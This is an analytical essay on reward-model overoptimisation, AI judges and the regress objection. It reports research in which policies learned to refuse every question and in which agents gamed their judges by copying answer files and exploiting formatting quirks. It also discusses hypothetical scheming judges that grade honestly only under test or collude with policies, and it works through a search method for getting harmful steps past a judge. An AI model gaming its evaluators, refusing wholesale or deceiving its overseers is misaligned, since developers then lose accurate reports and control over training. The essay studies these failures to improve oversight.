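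*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much smaller proxy learned from the comparisons. After the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, gold scores stayed positive even at large distances with the main methods. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

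The experiment supports retraining but doesn't confirm the formula's figures, because the methods that worked best didn't match the formula's assumptions. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. It gave the reward model more data each time, which probably improved the values of α and β. The most reliable method also returned the policy to its starting point before each round. When training instead continued from the previous policy, as the formula assumes, a policy that had already overoptimized often failed to recover. With one such method, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

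In this experiment, a model rather than people supplied the labels, and the researchers defined its judgments as correct. In practice, people would have to compare new answers in every round, including answers that training had made more persuasive. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer screens, describes a system called WebRL that trains its reward model on the agent's own recent attempts. The survey still lists robustness under sustained optimization as an open problem.

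### Looking for errors before the policy does

Retraining in rounds corrects the evaluator's errors only after the policy has found them. In adversarial training, a developer instead searches for answers that the evaluator overrates, labels them correctly and adds them to the evaluator's training data before the policy can exploit the errors.

The search has to find the errors that the policy will find. Kwa and colleagues' search algorithm found strings that a policy would almost never write, so correcting the scores of those strings would change little. Exposure is a better target. Lyu and colleagues measured it from 4,000 of the starting policy's answers, about 5 percent as many as a training run uses, and this was enough to find every pattern that could win. In their main runs, an exploited pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it met their definition of exploitation, so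 a developer who regularly read samples would have had some time to notice it.

It is less clear how well the corrections would hold. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used correct labels to train a model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and it did so accurately. But the solutions came from a policy that was no longer changing, so the experiment didn't test the new judge against a policy being optimized against it. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule, all four policies exploited something else. Training on examples could do better than a rule if the evaluator generalized from them, for instance by learning that an answer with no mathematics in it is never correct. It could also do worse, since further training can introduce new flaws, as it apparently did in the judge that accepted a lone "{" far more often than the model it was trained from.

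### Replacing judgment with a check

Judging is easier with a reference answer, because the judge only has to compare two answers. Yue and Vance gave one of their judges the reference answer and trained a Qwen policy on its verdicts. On one set of trivia questions, the policy scored 72.6 out of 100, compared with 65.5 when the same judge had no reference. Making the judge stricter without a reference raised the score only to 66.9 and led the policy to refuse 82 percent of the questions about former capitals whose answers it had known, while the policy trained with the reference refused none of them.

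Perfectly correct labels remove one cause of failure, but the policy can still turn out badly if the rewards or the training method are wrong. On another dataset, four of the six Qwen runs that Yue and Vance trained with an answer key ended with the policy saying "I don't know" to every question. The untrained model had scored 50.7 and refusing every question scored 50, so refusing lowered the score by only 0.7.

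A reference answer also doesn't help if the judge compares badly, as the judges that accepted "{" did. A program is harder to fool on such a narrow task. Lyu and colleagues' program agreed with a careful human check on 195 of 200 answers. It marked the other five wrong because the policy hadn't put its correct answers in the required box. Haosen Wang's program, which looked for a final number, made the same kind of mistake on 17 of 300 answers that it had marked wrong in runs where the policy's format had drifted. Errors like these can teach a policy to follow a format, but they don't reward wrong answers.

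Unit tests are a weaker check because they never cover everything that code might do. The policy learned to exploit its reward in many of the coding runs behind *SimHack*.

A proof checker comes closest to eliminating exploitation, but someone still has to write the theorem correctly in the formal language. A policy that can choose its own formal statement could prove an easier theorem than the one the developer wanted.

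What a policy learns from checks of this kind may also transfer less well to new problems. Kenton and colleagues found that training with an answer key raised the reward much more on the training problems than on new ones, and that this gap was smaller when training with a judge. They don't know why. Even so, the policy trained with the answer key was the most accurate on new problems.

The main limit is still that few tasks have such a check. For example, if a developer counts the sympathetic phrases in a reply to a grieving customer, the count is only another proxy for the quality of the reply.

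### Whether adding labels counts as aligning the evaluator

Retraining the evaluator on the policy's latest answers directly aligns it, in the sense of making it more accurate, provided the labels are correct. Wolf and colleagues also use the word "aligned", saying that their reward model became increasingly aligned with the gold model on the answers seen during optimization. Adversarial training is also meant to correct the evaluator's errors, but before the policy exploits them. Stopping optimization early leaves every error in place and only limits how far the policy can exploit it.

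Arguably, "aligning" is the wrong word for this work, which is just good engineering. When a shop's scales drift, someone recalibrates them with a known weight, and nobody calls the scales misaligned. A developer can likewise sample the policy's answers, compare the evaluator's scores with a standard, correct the errors and repeat the process on a schedule. The evaluator only has to be accurate enough on the answers that the policy gives. Talk of alignment may also lead people to look for hidden motives in a system that has none, when they should be counting its wrong acceptances. The evidence partly supports this view, since a few rounds of retraining prevented most of the collapse that Wolf and colleagues saw after the first round, and a few thousand samples were enough to measure exposure.

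Unlike apples on a set of scales, a policy in training shifts toward whatever its evaluator overrates. A calibration that was accurate last week may therefore be inaccurate today, even if the evaluator hasn't changed. Wahi makes a related distinction between a policy that adapts to a fixed evaluator and a process in which developers repair the evaluator and the policy then adapts to the repair. A fix that works in the first case may not last in the second.

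Calibrating a scale also requires a known weight. An answer key can serve that purpose for a maths problem, so retraining the evaluator can fairly be called calibration there. For the reply to a grieving customer, people have to decide what a good answer is before they can label anything. If they consistently prefer replies that sound warm but leave out the refund, each round of retraining will teach the evaluator that preference more accurately. Calling the process calibration avoids suggesting that the evaluator has motives, but the developer still has to decide what the policy should do, which is a large part of what makes the policy hard to align.

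## Whether the regress objection loses force if judges have no goals

According to the regress objection, the checks on an AI judge never reach a standard that is good enough to stop at. Checks on a shop's scale do reach one in practice. A shopkeeper who doubts the weight used to test the scale can ask a laboratory to compare it with a better one, and although someone could then doubt the laboratory, the checking soon reaches a weight that is accurate enough for selling apples. Whether the objection is right about AI judges depends partly on whether the developer is worried that the judge has bad motives or that it simply gives wrong scores.

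### The regress written out twice

The motive version of the objection goes like this:

1. A judge that wants something may choose its verdicts to get it.
2. The developer therefore needs a checker that can find out what the judge wants and report it honestly.
3. The checker may want something too, so it also needs a checker, and so on.

The accuracy version goes like this:

1. A judge may give wrong scores to some of the outputs that training will reach.
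2. The developer therefore needs correct scores for those outputs, to compare with the judge's.
3. Those scores come from another evaluator, which may also be wrong, so the developer needs correct scores to check that one, and so on.

The first premise of the motive version is false for a judge without goals. Such a judge has no reason to deceive its testers, to collude with a policy by passing work it could tell was bad, or to steer training toward a result it prefers. This makes it much easier to test. A colluding judge might grade honestly whenever it suspected a test, so even a large sample of its verdicts would be poor evidence of how it grades otherwise.

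The accuracy version never mentions what the judge wants, so removing the judge's goals leaves it exactly as it was.

The developer also has to know that the judge has no goals. That is obvious for a table of stored scores, but not for the Scientist AI Predictor or for a judge made from a general-purpose assistant. The evidence that the motive version of the regress stops is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the judge has no goals.

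*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) similarly distinguishes the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party delegates work to another whose interests may conflict with its own, from an epistemological problem, in which nobody has the correct answers. It proposes to ease the second problem by looking for logical inconsistencies between judges. For example, suppose two judges each mark the same 100 answers as right or wrong, and they disagree on 30. One of them must be wrong about each of those 30, so even without an answer key, we know that at least one judge has made 15 or more mistakes. But the method finds nothing when the judges agree, and judges from different companies can share the same mistakes, as they did about former capitals.

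### Why a longer chain of judges may not help

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives the accuracy version a mathematical form. It describes an evaluator by which inputs it can tell apart. In one example, a solution to a maths problem has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge that reads only the final answer sorts them into ten pairs and can't distinguish the valid solution in a pair from the flawed one. A longer rubric won't change that if it still covers only the final answer.

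A second judge that reads only the reasoning would separate every pair, so the two judges together could distinguish all 20 solutions. Five more copies of the original judge would add nothing. An extra judge's value therefore depends on whether it detects a difference that the others miss.

To certify that a judge notices enough, a developer would need an evaluator that notices more, and nobody has certified that one either. Mahran points out that this is a problem even if the chain of evaluators is finite. With 20 possible solutions, no evaluator can do better than tell all 20 apart, so the chain has a last possible step, but there is no way to establish that a particular evaluator has reached it. Someone who checks a more discerning evaluator may learn that it distinguishes two answers they can't tell apart, but this doesn't show them whether its verdicts on those answers are right.

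This argument does not assume that an evaluator has goals, and it is a strong argument about certainty. But a developer usually needs less than certainty, because the judge only has to tell good outputs from bad ones among those the policy will produce. For example, if a policy never reached a correct answer by flawed reasoning, a judge that read only the final answer would be good enough. Mahran also treats every standard as something that some agent holds, which is truer of opinions about writing than of arithmetic.

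### Where the accuracy version can stop

The regress could stop at a fact that people can check without judging quality. If a judge estimates the chance of rain tomorrow, tomorrow's weather is evidence of how good its estimates are. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AI alignment to fail, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, so "reality hits back" and training can correct the beliefs. Nothing similar happens to a system whose values look right in every case that people test but are wrong elsewhere. If a judge overrates cold replies to grieving customers, no measurement will contradict it. A customer might complain, but then the correction comes from another person's judgment.

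*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum from "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, to "fuzzy" tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define "bus" precisely. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

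The main example Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use is deciding whether the next generation of AI is safe to use. Researchers can't let a powerful system try to do serious harm just to see what happens, so they have to test substitutes, such as its honesty in an experiment, and judge how much the results reveal about its behaviour elsewhere. Physicists once widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, and later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe version of this kind of correction, because people might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

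Even a factual check works only if someone records the facts correctly and keeps the policy from tampering with or copying them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports failures of both kinds from several months of running systems that automatically rewrite an AI agent's instructions to raise its score. In one case, a software error recorded a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent noticed the missing clauses, the judge marked this as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In another, agents found files that contained the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 tests, while the same agent without access to files passed 32.

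#### Weaker pressure further up the chain

The accuracy version of the regress can also end if optimization pressure is limited. A judge's errors matter less if training is too short or too weak for the policy to learn to exploit them, and the same is true of errors in whatever checks the judge.

Suppose a policy receives nine million scores from a judge, and the developer chose that judge from ten candidates by comparing them with human labels. The policy has had millions of chances to find the judge's errors, while errors in the labels could affect only a choice among ten candidates. That choice applies only about 1.4 nats of pressure to the labels, according to the best-of-n formula. If the developer then used a few expert opinions to choose between two sets of labels, the pressure on those opinions would be about 0.2 nats.

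This suggests that the regress can weaken at higher levels, although that is an inference and not an experimental result. The chain can end at an imperfect evaluator if its errors are too rare for such weak selection to find. But the numbers measure only how strongly each level selects, and a very small or biased set of labels could still mislead a developer who used it just once.

### A reference that someone tunes against

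The remaining possibility is to stop the regress at a reference that nobody optimizes against. A developer could have experts label a set of answers, then use the labels only for checking. But if people start choosing judges by how well they match those labels, the match becomes another proxy.

Wahi's work includes a case of this. A judge rated code quality from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of experienced engineers. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge matched the engineers' ratings exactly on 12 of them (80 percent). On the full set of 54 directories, it matched the reference ratings on 28 (51.9 percent). If it kept its 12 matches on the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41 percent).

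A developer who saw only the 80 percent figure might have thought the judge was ready to use. Luck may explain part of the gap. A judge with a true agreement rate of 52 percent would match at least 12 of 15 ratings only about 2.5 percent of the time, but an optimizer tries many sets of instructions and keeps the best. In 28 independent attempts, the chance that at least one such judge would reach 80 percent is about even. This is only a rough guide, because successive versions of a prompt aren't independent.

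A larger set of reference ratings would withstand much more selection, because the same judge would have less than a one in 100 million chance of matching at least 80 of 100 ratings.

The result is weaker evidence about human judgment than it appears, because engineers rated only the original 15 directories. A language model rated the other 39, after Wahi had tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average. Where the judge and that model disagreed, the judge may have been right. The 51.9 percent therefore doesn't measure how often the judge agreed with people, but it does show that agreement on the tuning set was a poor guide to agreement with a broader set of ratings.

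Using a second model is also a small example of the regress. To check the judge on more code, Wahi needed more ratings and had to get them from a model whose own accuracy depended on the same 15 directories. Wahi acknowledges the problem and explains that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

Rewriting the judge's criteria didn't solve the problem either. In tests on all 54 directories, four successive revisions left agreement between 42.6 and 46.3 percent, no better than the original 46.3. A fifth change, which made the judge give its reasons before its rating, raised agreement to 51.9 percent. That was only three more matches than the original judge, so this improvement is uncertain.

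#### Keeping some cases hidden

Wahi's system also kept some test cases hidden from the part that rewrote instructions. In the largest set, 81 cases were available for tuning and 19 were hidden. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the tuning cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones, and Wahi takes this as evidence of real improvement.

The gain on the hidden cases was two out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged set could move the result by one. A more basic limit is that new cases can show whether the agent has memorized old ones, but not whether it has learned to exploit the judge. The judge was a language model that graded both groups by checking each answer against a written statement of what it should contain. An agent that had learned to use phrases the judge scores highly would probably improve on both groups. To end the regress, developers need hidden cases and a way of grading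 them that doesn't share the judge's errors.

### How accurate a judge has to be

The accuracy version of the regress would end sooner if a judge only had to be about as good as a person. In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was close to this standard. Barnett distinguished a function that people can query to find out whether an outcome is good or bad from an AI that understands human values and from an AI that cares about good outcomes. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to providing the function. It generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it usually followed the intention behind an instruction and not just the literal words.

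Barnett described a function that takes in a description of an outcome and returns a verdict, which is nearly the same thing as a goalless judge. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he thought it unreasonable to demand better-than-human judgment. Earlier warnings about AI described machines that granted a person's wish in some terrible way because the wish left out most of what the person valued. In those warnings, the person's own judgments seemed to be a sufficient account of what was missing.

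Nate Soares of MIRI replied that Barnett was measuring the wrong ability. Most people know what to do if a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Soares said the hard part is identifying something that remains good when a very powerful system pursues it as far as possible. People's answers to ethical dilemmas don't contain that information, even if a model reproduces them perfectly.

Barnett then asked whether ordinary people could identify such a thing. Soares said they couldn't do it directly, or in a form suitable for a superintelligent optimizer. He said sufficiently careful people might manage it indirectly, for example by having the AI work out what humanity would want after long reflection. But he warned against substituting a language model's representation of human reflection for real people, because small flaws in it could build up over a long chain of reasoning and lead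 to a very different result.

The earlier maths judge example shows how Barnett and Soares could both be right. The judge gave the correct verdict on 93 percent of the starting policy's answers, which is the kind of success Barnett had in mind. But unlimited optimization against the same judge produced a policy that was always wrong, and Soares was concerned about this kind of failure. They disagree mainly about how much optimization a judge has to withstand.

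Later experiments give each side some support. Developers have trained useful assistants with imperfect judges, so a judge can be worth using even if it isn't safe to optimize against it without limit. But a policy with only 8 billion parameters learned to refuse users' requests in a way that GPT-4.1, a successor to GPT-4, scored highly. This shows that a policy far short of superintelligence can find serious errors in a judge that seems sensible in ordinary use. It doesn't refute Barnett, because the experiment tested answers to general requests, not ethical judgment.

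Soares also thought most of the alignment problem was getting an AI to pursue any chosen aim at all. A perfect judge wouldn't solve that, since a policy could still behave well only when it expected to be scored.

### Errors that human raters share

The chain usually ends with human judgment, but Yudkowsky's list includes an argument against relying on it. Human raters make systematic errors, which he describes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". A model that learned to predict human ratings perfectly would have to learn these errors too. If another system then searched for the outputs with the highest predicted ratings, it would tend to find outputs that were rated highly because of the errors.

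*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models a human judge as a process that may answer the same question differently each time. A method that uses human judgments can overcome this randomness by repeating a question enough times, but it needs separate protection against systematic error.

If each of 101 raters is right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each rater gets the same kind of answer wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority is wrong on about 98 percent of those answers, and adding raters raises that share.

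This also answers an objection based on how well neural networks tolerate bad data. A network can learn to recognize handwritten digits even if there are twenty random labels for each correct one, because the random labels aren't all the same wrong digit. If most people labelled every badly written 7 as a 1, the network would learn to do the same.

But a regular error is also easier to correct than an irregular one. A developer who finds that raters prefer long answers can ask them to compare answers of similar length. Once the developer fixes one error, though, the policy may exploit another, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern.

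Yudkowsky also argues in the MIRI list that human ratings can't be a fully reliable standard for whether an AI's action was aligned. An action could get a high rating because it was good, or because it deceived the raters or gave the AI control over the ratings. He expects a sufficiently powerful optimizer to choose actions that deceive the raters or give it this control, with fatal results. The claim about systematic error is well supported. The fatal outcome would require an optimizer that is much stronger than the ones in these experiments and can act in the world, not just submit answers for grading.

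### Errors chosen by a goal and errors found by search

A judge that wanted insecure code to reach a company's servers could grade almost everything correctly and approve bad code only where the flaw would be useful. Its errors would be rare, and each would contribute to the same plan. If it recognized a test, it might make no errors. A developer would be unlikely to discover the problem by measuring the judge's accuracy.

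A judge without goals might approve just as much bad code, but its errors wouldn't depend on whether they helped anyone. It might miss one flaw in a calendar app and another in a game, with no plan connecting the two errors. If its settings were fixed, it would also make the same error every time on the same input, so investigators could reproduce the error.

The safety argument for the Scientist AI Predictor depends partly on this difference, because a predictor without a goal seems unlikely to make thousands of harmful mistakes in the same direction by chance.

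That reasoning assumes that nobody is choosing the inputs. An outside search could supply the coordination that a goalless predictor lacks, although this is an inference from the experiments on judges and Bengio and colleagues do not report it as a result. Suppose an attacker needs a judge to approve 10,000 harmful steps in a row, and the judge wrongly approves 1 percent of the possible versions of each step. If the attacker can see each verdict and try another version after a rejection, each step takes about 100 attempts on average. All 10,000 steps then take about a million attempts, which is fewer than the number of answers in a large training run.

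An attacker can exploit a judge without the judge's help if the judge makes errors and its verdicts reveal where they are. Similarly, a burglar can open a combination lock by trying one combination after another.

The calculation depends heavily on that feedback. If the attacker learned only at the end whether all 10,000 steps had passed, trying versions at random would be hopeless. A developer could also limit the number of attempts or stop the process after several rejections. And some steps might have no harmful version that the judge would approve.

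Ordinary training also differs from this attacker in that it favours any output the judge accepts, harmful or not, without specifically favouring a sequence that leads to disaster. It could produce thousands of similar errors, for example by teaching a chatbot to agree with every distressed user, because the same pattern would earn a high score each time. But many different errors would probably combine into a single plan only if something outside the judge pursued that plan, such as a policy with its own goal or a person using the system.

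A goalless judge is therefore safer than a judge with a bad goal, even if both have the same average accuracy, because it won't look for opportunities to fail and won't hide its errors during tests. How much safer it is depends on what is searching for its errors.

### Whether the objection loses most, some or none of its force

The argument that the regress objection loses most of its force starts from the fact that people can test a goalless judge without worrying that it will change its behaviour to mislead them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how to judge AI research that is hard for people to check. One way is to examine the research itself. Another is to study how the AI behaves on tasks that are easier to check, then predict how it will behave on harder ones. The main danger in the second method is scheming, in which an AI deliberately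 manipulates the evidence about itself. Carlsmith thinks that if people can rule this out, studying an AI's behaviour "can be extremely powerful", even without much understanding of its internal workings.

For judges, this would mean measuring how their errors change as tasks get harder, as engineers do with other instruments. Engineers can build a safe boiler without an infinite series of perfect thermometers because they learn how far a thermometer can be wrong and leave a margin.

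This argument is good when the easy and hard tasks are closely related and developers can later check their predictions, but it is weaker for conceptual questions. Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that "humans think about it" is a comparatively weak way to evaluate conceptual research. He is more hopeful that automated experiments could improve evaluation methods. A policy in training also drifts toward its evaluator's errors, unlike a boiler measured by a thermometer.

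#### The case that it loses none

At the other extreme, the objection may lose no force, because it concerns the judge's errors rather than its motives. A judge that is wrong about what people want will train a policy to be wrong in the same way, whether or not it has goals. To prevent this under strong optimization, a developer would need to specify what people want accurately enough to cover every output the policy could find. That is most of the original alignment problem, which the developer now has to solve for the judge.

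Adding a final authority may not help. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* discusses a plan to let an idealized version of a real person veto the launch of a powerful AI. If the procedure for constructing this idealized person and the AI's goal both rest on the same false assumption about human minds, the judge could approve a launch that the real person would have stopped had they understood the problem. This judge does have preferences, but the plan can fail in this way even if the judge isn't hostile.

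Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar danger in using each generation of AI to establish that the next is safe. They expect serious errors to get through even without scheming. Training the AIs that do this research to satisfy human reviewers removes only the errors that reviewers notice. The remaining errors may also be closely related, because the AIs share weights, training data and methods.

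Suppose people initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the next model is scheming, and ten papers then report no sign of it. Each paper would certainly report this if the model were not scheming, and would have a 50 percent chance of reporting it if it were. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. If all ten depend on one assumption and would be right or wrong together, they provide only as much evidence as one paper, and the chance is still 33 percent. People could mistake the second situation for the first even if nobody lies.

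Another argument that the objection keeps its full force is that delegating evaluation requires an agent people can trust. Before anyone can test for misbehaviour, someone has to decide what counts as misbehaviour in cases the rules don't settle. Testing is easier to delegate because people can check the results against a rule, but they have no such standard for checking decisions about what the rule should be.

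On this view, people who hand over those decisions have to trust whoever makes them. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen distinguishes trust from reliance. Scientists use many results they can't check themselves, and they can trust the colleagues who produced them because scientists hold one another responsible. A machine can't be responsible in this sense, so people can only rely on it. If Koskinen is right, removing a judge's goals doesn't make it trustworthy, and may remove the commitment to doing the job well that trust requires.

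Others accept that delegation requires trust but deny that the judge must be a moral agent. They propose that people could trust a judge that can handle cases the rules leave open, does so predictably, and lets people correct it. A frozen, goalless judge could be predictable and correctable, but it is hard to know whether it handles the open cases well, since that takes some independent idea of what a good decision would be. The demand for trust therefore leads back to the accuracy version. That demand is a good reason not to treat every evaluation task as a matter of calibration, but it doesn't show that a judge with goals would be any easier to check.

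#### The case that it loses some

The evidence best fits the view that the regress objection loses some, but not all, of its force if judges have no goals. A judge without goals avoids a whole class of failures, including those that are hardest to detect by testing. It still needs a correct reference, and how much this matters depends on the task and the optimization pressure.

For a maths problem with a formal proof checker, very little of the regress remains, because nobody needs another judge to decide whether the proof is valid. For customer service replies, a developer can limit the training, have people read samples of the latest replies, and stop if the replies get worse. These people will make mistakes too, but the policy may not have had enough training to learn to exploit many of them.

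Wahi's system is an example of such a compromise. A language model reviews each proposed change to an agent's instructions, but fixed rules can reject a change that the reviewer approves, and the system tests every approved change before keeping it. Of 13 changes that the system rejected or reversed, six had the reviewer's approval but lowered the agent's score, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The system caught those mistakes without needing a reliable reviewer. However, it can still keep a change that fools both the reviewer and the scorer if the scorer is also a language model.

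The objection keeps nearly all its force when people use judges to decide whether a system more capable than themselves is safe. People have few facts they can check, the system may be very good at finding the judge's errors, and a mistake may be impossible to reverse. A goalless judge would still be better than one that might take the system's side. But people would have to know that its verdicts were right about outputs they couldn't evaluate themselves, and they couldn't infer that from its lack of goals.
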